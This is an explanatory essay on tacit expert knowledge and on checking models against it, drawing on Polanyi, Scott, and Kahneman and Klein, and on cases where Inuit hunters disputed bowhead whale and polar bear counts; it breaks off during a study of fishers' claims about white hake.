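# Checking AI and scientific models with expert knowledge that is hard to put into words

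## What tacit knowledge is and why it is hard to check a model with it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully state as rules or facts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could look at an infant and see that a dangerous infection was starting, before any blood test came back positive. When the researchers asked the nurses how they knew, they at first had no answer.

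Suppose the latest test is negative and the nurse still thinks the infant is ill. The doctor in charge has to weigh a laboratory result, which comes from a known method and which anyone can look up, against a colleague's conviction. Hospitals, courts, companies and wildlife agencies mostly act on reasons and numbers because other people can inspect them afterwards, and the nurse has neither. People have the same trouble when they object to a model's output, such as an estimate of a whale population, a flood map or a piece of computer code. An overseer is a person who checks a model's output and can accept, question, correct or reject it. An overseer with long experience may be right that the output is wrong but have no way of showing it, and may feel just as sure when mistaken.

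### Knowing how, and being unable to tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell"; his later and better-known wording is that we can know more than we can tell. A cyclist can keep her balance even if her theory of how she does it is entirely wrong. People can recognise a friend at a glance, though any description they give of him would also fit millions of strangers. When investigators showed the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. Polanyi also counted medical diagnosis and the identification of insect species as tacit knowledge. Students learn both by practising on real cases under a teacher, and a textbook list of symptoms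 is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it to patients.

Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A doctor relies on many small details to attend to the disease, without attending to the details themselves. If she switches her attention to the details, she loses sight of the whole, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. So asking an expert to explain a judgment can spoil it, even when the expert is able to give reasons. Polanyi did think that breaking a skill into parts could deepen it, if the person then put the parts back together.

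Polanyi cites an experiment in which two psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when the experimenters asked which syllables they were, the subjects named the wrong ones. A person's judgment can therefore be sound even when his explanation of it is false. If an institution disproves an overseer's stated reason for an objection, it has neither disproved the objection nor found support for it.

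The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in the 1940s. As Stanley and Williamson (2001) summarise his view in *Knowing How*, knowing how to do something is an ability, whereas knowing that something is the case is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. Ryle's best-known argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is a regress. Thinking over a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent thinking, that thinking would need still earlier thinking, and nobody could ever begin. Stanley and Williamson replied that knowing how is itself a kind of knowing that. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls their proposal highly contested, and philosophers on both sides have since offered alternatives. The outcome makes only a limited difference to checking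 models, because even if the nurse's skill does consist of true propositions, she cannot state them when the doctor asks.

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to whether people could put it into words and how much effort that would take. He set out the division in the book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and defended it in a reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has told it yet. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realize that the listener needs to hear it. Getting it mainly takes time and the right question. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins holds that science can in principle describe it, but the description takes research, and a novice who reads it still has to learn to ride. Collective tacit knowledge belongs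 to a community, and people pick it up by taking part in the community's life. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on what people around the baker accept. Collins thinks nobody will make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that no series of small steps from present knowledge leads there.

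These kinds of tacit knowledge all feel alike to the person who has them, and Collins adds that they mostly occur together. So when an expert can't explain something, an interviewer cannot tell in advance whether more questions will help. They did help with the nurses. The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a semi-structured interview that takes an expert back through particular incidents and probes for what she noticed. It is one form of elicitation, which is any procedure for getting knowledge out of a person in a form others can use. The interviews yielded a range of cues, some of them new to the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor reasoning from adult patients would have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers built a training programme on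 them. This is about as well as elicitation can go, and it took skilled interviewers and a lot of patience.

### Legibility and mētis

Some of the difficulty lies with the people who have to act on the knowledge. The political scientist James Scott uses the word "legibility" for what officials gain when local life takes a standard form that a stranger can read. In his Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), he describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. Durham residents call it the Guilford Road, and Guilford residents call it the Durham Road. Each name gives local people the most useful fact about the road, which is where it goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher needs to know which one a caller means. State maps call the road Route 77, and Scott acknowledges that standard forms like this save lives.

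Measurements also leave things out. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to treat a forest as a quantity of saleable timber. They sorted trees into five size classes, calculated the volume of wood in each, and drew up tables of sustainable yield. The tables omitted fodder, thatch, medicinal bark and nearly all the animals. The foresters then planted new forests to suit the method, with one species of one age in straight rows. For nearly a century the yields were steady and the costs low, so all the figures would have contradicted a woodsman who objected in the early decades. After that, the soil that the old forest had built up became depleted, and growth declined steeply.

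A legibility demand is a requirement that knowledge take a standard form before an institution will act on it. An agency may want numbers or lines on a map, and a company that trains language models may want written grading criteria. Putting a witness's knowledge into the required form can change its meaning.

Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), uses the Greek word mētis for the know-how that standard forms tend to miss, by which he means practical skill and acquired intelligence in responding to surroundings that keep changing. His clearest example is the harbour pilot, who takes over from a ship's captain near port. The pilot knows the currents, shifting sandbars and unmarked reefs of one harbour, and much of this knowledge would be irrelevant in the next. This is situated expertise, meaning skill and knowledge that come from long work in one setting and may not hold outside it. Captains,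 harbourmasters and insurers all agree that the pilot's knowledge must prevail in the harbour, and nobody asks the pilot to justify each turn in writing. The arrangement probably works because people can easily see whether the ship reaches its berth or runs aground.

Some mētis is fairly easy to translate into science. According to legend, Native Americans told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear, and a botanist could restate the rule in terms of soil temperature. Scott suspects that the saying was already a distortion. People who lived by such signs watched many of them at once, and a prudent planter might wait if the other signs did not match the oak leaves. A single rule recorded by an interviewer may therefore leave out much of the practice it came from.

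Scott plainly sympathizes with the practitioners, but he also lists their weaknesses. Farmers experiment without proper controls and so draw false inferences. They cannot observe some things that a laboratory can detect, and a method that works on one farm may do harm across a region. He also calls local knowledge partisan, because its holder wants a particular outcome. Scott presents this as a strength, since a sailor cares about the current voyage and not about average losses. A regulator who hears from people whose income depends on the ruling has reason to be more wary of it.

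### Local ecological knowledge

Local ecological knowledge, or LEK, is what people know about animals, plants and places from living and working among them. Writers often call it traditional ecological knowledge, or TEK, when generations have handed it down. Fabricius, Scholes and Cundill, in *Mobilizing Knowledge for Integrated Ecosystem Assessments*, drew on it for a study of southern Africa's ecosystems. They found it most useful for coping with daily problems and noticing early signs of change. They describe it as mostly tacit, but they use the word more loosely than Polanyi did, to mean knowledge that people hold in memory and have not written down. People can explain much of it when asked. At Mt. Coke in South Africa, researchers turned residents' knowledge of their area into formal maps, which showed that trees were denser farther from the village, because people had used up the fuel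 wood close by.

Local ecological knowledge (LEK) also has gaps. In the Great Fish River basin, unpalatable shrubs spread after livestock numbers had stayed high for an unusually long time. Local people had never seen such an invasion and had no remedy for it. People also tend to miss slow changes, such as soil erosion.

Disputes between scientists and people with local ecological knowledge (LEK) are a useful record because there have been so many of them. For decades hunters, fishers and residents have told scientists that a count or a model was wrong, and in some of these disputes independent evidence later showed who was right. In those cases we can ask what the objectors knew and how they put it, which is more informative than a general debate about whose knowledge deserves respect. Testing a claim or a model against evidence that nobody used to produce it is called validation. Fabricius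 and his colleagues checked claims from both sides. Scientists compared local accounts with surveys, historical sources and maps, and residents challenged the scientists' interpretations at public meetings.

### When to trust an intuition

Independent evidence often arrives years after a decision, so institutions need a way to judge in the meantime whether an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman and Klein tried to provide one, though they had started from opposing views. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which confident people were wrong. Both accepted the economist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation leads the expert to remember something that contains the answer.

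If that is right, skilled intuition needs a regular environment, one with stable relations between what a person can observe and what happens next. It also needs enough practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, however much experience they have, because their environments have almost no regularities to learn.

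Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not others. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, so a good record on one task is weak evidence of skill at a related one.

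An expert's confidence does not show that these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein write that "there is no subjective marker" that separates correct intuitions from faulty ones. People tend to be more confident when the information they have is consistent, and weak evidence is very consistent when it repeats itself. Kahneman had learnt this in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each man and could predict how he would perform. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value.

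Even a well-founded intuition does not always beat a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical prediction did better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from their consistency. In another study, a researcher built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians from that clinician's own diagnoses, and the models were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians themselves. But a formula needs the right variables, and it needs conditions to stay roughly the same. Someone who knows the place or the patients may be well placed to notice when the variables are wrong or conditions have changed.

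### Alarms, pointers and corrections

Objections differ in how much information they give the people responsible for a model. Suppose a computer has planned the course the harbour pilot's ship will take to its berth. If the pilot only says he dislikes the course, that is an alarm, a sign that something is wrong. If he adds that the trouble is near the harbour mouth, but does not know what it is, that is a pointer, which shows others where to look. If he says the plan assumes too much depth there because the sandbar has moved since the last survey, that is a correction, a claim that a particular assumption is false.

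A correction is the easiest to test, because someone can measure the depth without relying on the pilot's experience. A pointer is worth following whenever looking takes little effort. An alarm gives other people nothing to inspect, so they can judge it only by the record of the person who raises it. Someone must have kept that record, including the times when the pilot was content with a bad course.

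The value of an alarm also depends on the model. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs at which the overseer raises an alarm, and *f* the share of correct outputs at which he raises one anyway. The chance that a given alarm is justified is

*eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Suppose an overseer catches 80 per cent of a model's errors and objects to 10 per cent of its correct outputs. If the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, two in three of his objections are justified. If the model improves until it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, only about one in seven are justified, although his skill hasn't changed. His objections may still be worth a second look when checking is easy and a missed error would do serious harm, but they are a much weaker reason to override the model, meaning to act against its output.

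Experts are probably better at noticing that something is wrong than at explaining what it is. Kahneman and Klein point out that an expert who notices an anomaly is detecting a break in a pattern in the outside world, whereas people have little skill at working out the basis of their own judgments. Fabricius and colleagues report a fitting example from the South African village of Machibi, where livestock were producing fewer young. Villagers had also noticed more spider webs on the shrubs invading their pasture, and they came to blame the spiders. The cause was actually poorer grazing, and the webs had always been there but had become easier to see. An official who tested only the villagers' explanation could have ruled out the spiders and missed the failing pasture.

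### What human oversight of AI asks of experts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the definition lists professional judgment separately from established criteria and the law, it leaves room for tacit knowledge. The paper also describes monitoring as signal detection, a process similar to an alarm, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act.

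Their template for organisations leaves less room for tacit knowledge. It asks for a record of the rationale behind each decision, for accountability and audit. This is reasonable, but an overseer who has only a sense that something is wrong must either leave the rationale blank or write down a reason that may not be the real one.

Many experts are moving from doing a task to checking a machine that does it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their role, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work, and the chance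 to confer with colleagues and with the AI. The workshops were small, and the task was relatively easy because everyone had a sample solution.

Moving from doing a task to overseeing it may also erode the skill that the overseer is there to supply. Someone who no longer grades, diagnoses or forecasts loses the practice and feedback on which Kahneman and Klein's conditions depend. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that operators grow less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Counting corrections may not reveal the decline, because a low correction rate can mean either that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, as Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice*. They recommend seeded checks, in which someone occasionally slips test cases into the reviewer's work.

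## Bowhead whales: hunters who disputed a census

The bowhead is a large Arctic whale that the Native peoples of coastal Alaska have hunted for more than 2,000 years. Each spring most of the western Arctic's bowheads leave the Bering Sea and swim past Point Barrow, at Alaska's northern tip, following channels of open water in the sea ice called leads. Commercial whalers killed over 19,000 of these bowheads between 1848 and 1915. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, later protected the species but let Native hunters keep taking whales for food. In June 1977 the IWC withdrew that exemption, partly because of a count that the hunters thought was badly wrong.

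### The count and the ban

Tillman's *A Scientific Perspective of the Bowhead Whale Problem* gives the figures that alarmed the commission. Hunters landed an average of 10 whales a year from 1945 to 1969 and 30 a year from 1970 to 1977. In 1977 they landed 29 and struck another 82 that got away, and nobody knew how many of those died. Federal scientists had camped on the ice at Point Barrow for two springs and tried to watch the nearshore lead around the clock. They counted 352 whales in 1976 and 327 in 1977. Adjusting for the hours when nobody was watching raised these counts to 762 and 715.

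The scientists knew that their figure of 715 could have left out whales that swam by under water, used leads farther offshore, passed before or after the survey, or stayed behind in the Chukchi Sea. They might also have counted some whales twice. The IWC's Scientific Committee settled on a range of 600 to 2,000, with a best estimate of 1,300. Old whaling records suggested an original population of 11,700 to 18,000, so the whales seemed to be down to 7 to 11 per cent of their former number. The committee concluded that any hunting could hold back their recovery.

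The whalers responded by forming the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, with one member from each community that hunted bowheads. Native hunters also helped the US government draw up a plan for a small hunt. In December 1977 the IWC lifted the ban and allowed hunters to land 12 whales or strike 18 in 1978, whichever came first. Its Scientific Committee still advised against any hunt on biological grounds, but the IWC gave weight to the hunters' need for food and to their culture. Huntington (2000), in *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science*, calls the fight against the ban a political one. The scientific dispute was about the size of the quota, which depended on the number of whales.

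### What the captains knew

Harry Brower Sr. was one of the senior Iñupiat whaling captains who disputed the count. According to Project Jukebox, an oral history collection, he was an expert harpooner in his youth and started his own crew in the mid-1940s. He worked as a carpenter at the Naval Arctic Research Laboratory in Barrow and helped visiting scientists for more than thirty years. *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*, by the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management, quotes him: "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting." He said many whales were out in the ice, where nobody at Barrow could see them pass.

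Huntington identifies two assumptions behind the census that the whalers rejected. One was that all the migrating whales passed within sight of the observers. The other was that the whales stopped migrating when pack ice closed the lead, the lane of open water. The whalers had seen whales while travelling over the ice when the lead was closed, and also at the pack ice on the far side, which they reached by boat when the lead was open.

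Tillman's list of possible errors shows that the scientists had already thought of whales in offshore leads. The captains told them that there were many such whales, and added the point about closed leads, which is not on his list. Their objection was a correction, in the previous section's terms, because they identified which assumptions were false. It required little tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since the captains could say what they had seen and where, and the elders had been saying it for years. Their knowledge was closer to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which remains hidden only until someone tells it and someone else listens.

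The census has also relied on the whalers' ability to read sea ice, which is harder to put into words. In 2001, Warren Matumeak, another senior captain, advised the counting crew on ice conditions and safety.

### Listening under the ice

In the 1980s researchers tested the captains' claims with underwater microphones, called hydrophones. They placed several along the edge of the lead and recorded whale calls day and night. Each call reached the hydrophones at slightly different times, and the researchers could use the differences to locate the whale. The department's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* describes the equipment, which technicians at first monitored from a shed on runners that they could drag away if the ice broke up.

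The hydrophones detected bowheads travelling while the lead was closed, some of them under the ice as far as 20 km from its edge. The whales were breathing through cracks or breaking thinner ice from below with the tops of their heads. Aerial surveys flown straight out from the shore, well beyond the observers' view, showed that the whales were moving north across a wider area than the nearshore lead. Both methods tested the captains' claims, because if the captains had been wrong, the hydrophones would have detected few calls during closures and the aircraft would have found few whales far from shore.

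### From a count to a population

Observers stand on a perch, a high point on the ice beside the lead, and measure each whale's position with a surveying instrument to avoid counting it twice. *Updated 1978-2001 abundance estimates and their correlations* (Zeh and Punt, 2005) explains how statisticians estimate the population from these sightings.

They begin with the whales that pass within 4 km of the perch, which is about as far as observers can see one. Even there, observers miss some. From 1978 to 1985 the census had two perches, and by comparing their sightings the statisticians could estimate the chance of spotting a whale at a given distance, in given visibility, with a given number of observers. They divide each count by that chance. They then fill in the hours and days without a usable watch from the days around them. The result is *N*₄, the estimated number of whales that passed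 within 4 km. The hydrophones and aircraft supply *P*₄, the share of all passing whales that came within that distance. The population is then

*N* = *N*₄ / *P*₄.

Suppose that 50 whales a day pass within range for 20 days, and that the lead then closes for 10 days and observers see nothing. Observers who believe that whales stop when the lead closes will report 1,000. If the whales actually kept coming at the same rate, 1,500 passed within range. If half of all the whales also passed too far out for anyone to see, *P*₄ is 0.5 and the population is 1,500 / 0.5 = 3,000. The observers would have reported a third of the true number even though they counted every whale they could see. The next year's count would probably be similar because it would miss whales for the same reasons, so the close agreement between the 1976 and 1977 counts was no evidence that either was right.

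Zeh and Punt estimate that on average about 70 per cent of bowheads pass within 4 km. Dividing a count by 0.70 to correct for the rest raises it by about 43 per cent. But the share changes with the ice, and by their figures it would typically fall between about 54 and 92 per cent. In a year when the true share was 54 per cent, dividing by the average would give a population estimate about a quarter too low. They therefore combine the average with each year's acoustic or aerial measurements where these exist.

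The IWC agreed to allow for closed leads and for whales beyond view. According to the borough's wildlife department, the estimates "essentially doubled" and the quota rose accordingly. Huntington reports a larger increase, from 2,000–3,000 whales to 6,000–8,000. An average correction of 43 per cent for distance could not have produced such an increase by itself. The rest presumably came from the closed leads, whales that observers had overlooked at close range, and perhaps some population growth.

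### Correction and growth

The captains deserve credit for only part of the difference between the 1977 figure and today's, because the bowhead population has also grown. NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024), the federal assessment of the stock, lists estimates for years back to 1978 that include the corrections, so it is possible to separate the growth from the effect of the corrections.

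| Year | Estimated whales | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,300 | IWC committee's best estimate |
| 1978 | 4,765 | Corrected ice-based census |
| 1993 | 8,167 | Corrected ice-based census |
| 2001 | 10,545 | Corrected ice-based census |
| 2011 | 16,820 | Corrected ice-based census |
| 2019 | 14,025 | Ice-based census without hydrophones |
| 2019 | 17,175 | Aerial survey |

The estimates rose thirteenfold, from 1,300 whales in 1977 to 16,820 in 2011. Nearly all of the rise from 1,300 to 4,765 in the first year reflects better estimation, because no whale population can grow that fast. The rise from 4,765 to 16,820 over the next 33 years reflects real growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. This split is approximate because the 1978 figure is uncertain by roughly 30 per cent. But even the top of the committee's 1977 range, 2,000 whales, was less than half the corrected estimate for 1978.

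Aerial photographs partly support the census. Researchers recognise individual bowheads in them and estimate the population from how often the same whales reappear. This gave between 4,719 and 7,331 whales for 1986 and 12,631 for 2004, both broadly in line with the census. For 2011 it gave 27,133, far above the census figure, which the Scientific Committee preferred because it was more precise.

The drop in 2019 shows how easily the old error can return. Givens, George and colleagues, in *Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whale (Balaena mysticetus) abundance estimate*, had no hydrophone recordings from that spring. Closed leads interrupted the watch early in the migration, and later the leads were so wide that some whales passed too far away to see. The researchers think their figure is too low and do not read it as a decline. The official estimate of 15,229 whales is a weighted average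 of the two 2019 surveys.

The next estimate should be better. In spring 2025 observers made their largest raw count ever, over 1,000 whales more than in 1993 or 2011, while a grid of hydrophones recorded on the sea floor. According to the department's newsletter, *The Towline* (2025), a preliminary estimate is due in autumn 2026 and submission to the IWC in 2027. Until then, the estimate in use is 15,229. The IWC now allows 67 strikes a year, plus up to 33 carried over from earlier years, compared with 18 in 1978.

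### Why the objection succeeded

The scientists knew from the captains' objection where to point their instruments. If Brower had said only that the number felt too low, they would have had nothing to measure. An agency may leave out such testimony when nobody can verify it, as happened with what people said about sheep in the Yukon's Ruby Range.

It also mattered who controlled the census. The federal government handed it to the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission in 1981, and the North Slope Borough took it over in 1982. The elders had been telling scientists for years that the estimates were too low. Now the people who planned the research answered to the hunters, who could insist that somebody look under the ice. It is hard to say whether federal scientists would have done this without them. They had begun aerial work by 1979 and knew the count was incomplete, but had less reason to hurry.

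The new arrangement has a weakness. In *Ice-Based Census*, the department's staff call maintaining the bowhead quota one of their main goals, so they have an interest in a high count. There are some safeguards: the statistical method is published, the IWC's Scientific Committee reviews the results, and the photographs provide a partly independent check. The borough's scientists also published an estimate for 2019 that was lower than the one for 2011. The commission would have had much less protection against wishful thinking if it had relied on the whalers' word alone.

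Other claims by whalers have also held up. Barrow hunters said the spring migration came in three pulses, and aerial photographs showed mostly younger whales in the first, middle-sized whales in the second and mainly mothers with young in the third. Yupik whalers mapped the migration as passing mainly west of St. Lawrence Island, and radio tracking and aerial surveys confirmed this. But the department's account lists only claims that research confirmed, so it can't be used to calculate how often whalers are right. Huntington, who argues for using such knowledge, says it is sometimes wrong and that accepting it without question is "as foolish as its unquestioning rejection".

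### Baffin Bay: more bears than the model, but thinner ones

Inuit hunters in eastern Canada made a similar-looking objection about polar bears, and the evidence supported only part of it. Scientists had estimated the number of bears in Baffin Bay, between Canada and Greenland, from fieldwork in the 1990s. They then simulated the population using the birth and death rates from that period and the number of bears hunters were killing. Every simulation projected a decline, and the modelling implied a population of 1,546. ArcticToday's *Nunavut Inuit group will lobby to lift polar bear ban* reports that in 2010 the government of Nunavut, the Canadian territory on the bay's western side, recommended cutting its hunters' quota from 105 bears to 64. Around the same time, the United States and the European Union banned imports of polar bear trophies from the area. Inuit on Baffin Island said there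 were plenty of bears.

*Re-Assessment of the Baffin Bay and Kane Basin Polar Bear Subpopulations* (Atkinson, Born and colleagues, 2016) reports the survey that followed. From 2011 to 2013, crews shot darts that took a small tissue sample from each bear, and the DNA served as a mark. The share of marked bears among those that crews or hunters later came across indicated the size of the population. The estimate was 2,826 bears, with a range of 2,059 to 3,593, and even the low end is well above 1,546.

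James Eetoolook, vice president of the organisation that represents Inuit under Nunavut's land claim, said that the result proved Inuit knowledge accurate. He had a strong case on the number of bears, but the survey did not show that the population had grown. The researchers recalculated the 1990s figure as 2,173, with a range of 1,252 to 3,093, which overlaps heavily with the range of the new estimate. The fieldwork had also changed since the 1990s, when crews covered less than half the area and spent less effort inland and in the fjords. Fewer than 30 per cent of radio-collared females were inside the search area then, because many bears were still out on the summer ice. By the 2010s that ice had almost gone, and 70 to 80 per cent were inside the search area.

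So the 1990s surveys probably missed bears for much the same reason that the 1977 count missed whales. Researchers could measure the missing share of whales in several years and apply what they learnt to the others, but the old bear data were too sparse for this. The bear researchers could show that searching only the smaller area would lower an estimate by about 10 per cent, but not how many more bears had been out on the ice.

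The bears' health, a separate question from their number, had worsened. They were thinner than in the 1990s, and females had fewer cubs when the spring ice broke up early. They also spent 20 to 30 more days a year on land, where they have little access to seals. This could explain why people on the coast met more bears even if the total had not changed. Inuit had also reported thinner bears, so their evidence did not all point to a thriving population. Eetoolook expected the bears to adapt because he had seen them hunt in open water and on land in summer, but a count of present bears cannot confirm that forecast.

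### Davis Strait: a local rise and a regional fall

The disagreement in Davis Strait, south of Baffin Bay, may not have been real. The Wildlife Society reports estimates of about 2,190 bears in 2005–2007 and 1,944 in 2017–2018. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Results of Davis Strait (DS) 2017-2018 polar bear study* gives slightly different averages, 2,158 and 2,015, and a range of 1,603 to 2,588 for the later one. That range includes the earlier average, so the evidence for any decline is weak. Yet Jim Goudie, a deputy minister in Nunatsiavut, the Inuit region of northern Labrador, who had taken part in some of the surveys, said there were more polar bears there than ever before.

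Both claims can be true. Suppose a region has 2,100 bears, 200 of them along one coast. Some years later it has 2,000, with 300 along that coast. People living there see 50 per cent more bears, while the region has lost about 5 per cent. Kylee Dunham, an ecologist who worked on the estimate, suggested that shrinking sea ice might be pushing bears towards people in this way. Nobody has tested this in Davis Strait, because neither study fitted bears with collars and there are no recent data on where they go. Goudie's observation might also mean that the survey undercounted the bears in an enormous area.

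A manager who hears such an objection should therefore ask which places and months it covers, then compare it with the survey results for those places and months. The right scale also depends on the decision. The regional total is the relevant figure for a quota that several jurisdictions share. A village deciding whether it needs a polar bear patrol should go by the number of bears nearby, regardless of how many there are across the strait.

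### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The bowhead dispute took years to settle, and the Baffin Bay survey appeared six years after the recommendation to cut the quota. Somebody had to set a quota in the meantime. If the population is small, a high quota may shrink it further, and slow-breeding animals take decades to recover. But setting a low quota when whales are plentiful needlessly deprives people of food, income and part of their way of life, and they have less reason to cooperate with the next survey.

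Let *p* be the chance that the population is as small as the model implies, *H* the harm from hunting at the usual level if it is, and *L* the loss from restricting the hunt if it is not. Restriction is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when

*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*).

If the harm would be nine times as bad as the loss, a manager should restrict hunting whenever the chance of a small population is above 10 per cent. Hunting could then be restricted even if objectors were 80 per cent likely to be right. This is defensible only if someone has estimated *L*, and hunters are usually the people best able to describe it. How much risk to accept is also a political question. Atkinson and colleagues declined to recommend a harvest for Baffin Bay because the Canada-Greenland commission that had asked for one never told them its aims or how much risk it would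 tolerate.

A manager often has better options than a full hunt or none. NOAA Fisheries assumes that a whale population can grow by at most about 4 per cent a year, not counting hunting deaths. At that rate, 1,300 bowheads would add 52 whales a year and 4,765 would add about 190. The 111 strikes of 1977 were too many if the committee was right and probably sustainable if the captains were. The 1978 limit of 18 strikes was below the 24 whales that even a population of 600 might add. A population that small would still have had almost no room to recover, and the limit gave hunters less than half their recent landings. But the IWC could defend the limit for a short time without deciding who was right, and it came with a US promise of much more research.

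A manager in Baffin Bay had good reason to distrust the projection in 2010. The scientific working group called it unreliable that year because its data were from the 1990s and such simulations normally run no more than 10 to 15 years past their data. That made the number of bears more uncertain, but it was not evidence that the number was high. Some restriction on hunting may have been reasonable given the loss of sea ice. However, the burden fell mostly on the three communities that hunt those bears, Pond Inlet, Clyde River and Qikiqtarjuaq, and Eetoolook later asked governments to remedy this. A temporary limit would be fairer if the agency that imposed it also compensated the hunters and committed to a date for the next survey. The IWC now requires a new bowhead estimate at least every ten years.

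## Arctic seabirds and white hake: testing what hunters and fishers report

The whaling captains were right about the bowheads, but people retell that story partly because they were right, so it gives little idea of how often such objections are correct. To find out, researchers have to check local reports against independent evidence and include the ones that turn out to be wrong. Gilchrist, Mallory and Merkel (2005), in *Can Local Ecological Knowledge Contribute to Wildlife Management?*, noted that several papers discussed the benefits of local ecological knowledge but few examined its reliability. They compared Inuit reports about four kinds of northern bird with surveys of the same populations.

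### Four kinds of bird

Inuit reported that many eiders, which are large sea ducks, had died. Biologists then surveyed the population and found it had fallen by 75 per cent. Inuit also said that ivory gulls had become scarcer, and surveys later measured a fall of 85 per cent. Reports about the gulls were inconsistent only in the one village where people rarely saw them. Inuit knowledge of harlequin ducks was patchy.

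Hunters had noticed fewer murres, seabirds that nest in crowded colonies on cliffs, and surveyors also found fewer. Most hunters said the birds had moved somewhere else, but the surveyors found no new colonies.

Gilchrist and colleagues judged local knowledge useful for three of the four species, but they advised caution about decisions based mainly on it "in the absence of scientific scrutiny". Four species are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest what makes a report more or less reliable.

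Frequent contact with the animal seems to matter a good deal. The ivory gull is good evidence for this because the villages reported on the same species, and the people who seldom saw it gave the inconsistent answers. People can also seldom meet an animal that is common. Prado, Murrieta and colleagues (2014), in *Local and scientific knowledge for assessing the use of fallows*, interviewed 36 men in three Brazilian forest communities and set up automatic cameras in the same kinds of forest. The tayra, a relative of the weasel, was the second most photographed animal, and 93 per cent of its photographs were from the daytime. The men said they hardly ever met one, and only 48 per cent of them said it was active by day.

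It also matters whether people saw the thing they report or inferred it. A hunter at a murre colony can see that there are fewer birds than before, but not whether the missing ones died or left, because the colony looks the same either way. Somebody has to search elsewhere to find out. A die-off of eiders is easier to report correctly because people can find the bodies.

The murre hunters also had a stake in the answer, because there may be a strong reason to restrict hunting if the birds have died but little reason if they have moved. This doesn't show that the hunters' interests shaped their explanation, but a manager should probably ask for more evidence when an explanation suits the person who offers it. Fear may also affect what people report. *Divergences between scientific and indigenous and local knowledge can be helpful* (University of Helsinki, 2021) describes a study of herders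 in northern Kenya, who could perceive carnivores as more abundant when the animals threatened their livelihoods and safety. The herders also told the lead researcher, Miquel Torrents-Ticó, that they saw cheetahs. He doubted them until one of his cameras photographed a cheetah a year later. So the herders could be right that an animal was present and still overestimate how many there were.

### Fishers who said that hake eat lobsters

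The fishers of St. Georges Bay, Nova Scotia, depend heavily on lobster. They also used to catch white hake, a bottom-living relative of cod, but the government closed that fishery in 1995 after catches collapsed. While gutting hake, fishers had found what they took to be young lobsters in the stomachs. They feared that a recovering hake population would eat the lobsters that the fishers depended on.

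Scientists had already examined 2,287 hake in 1996 and found lobster in three. The fishers answered that the scientists had sampled in the wrong places at the wrong time of year. The bowhead captains had made much the same objection to the whale census, and nobody could have told from the wording which of the two groups was right.

University researchers, the federal fisheries department and the fishers' association tested the objection together (Davis, Hanson and colleagues, 2004, *Local ecological knowledge and marine fisheries research*). They let fishers decide where and when to sample, so they had to choose which fishers to ask. Researchers often say little about how they make this choice. Davis and Wagner (2003), in *Who Knows?*, examined ten widely cited articles on local ecological knowledge and found that only three described how the researchers had chosen their experts.

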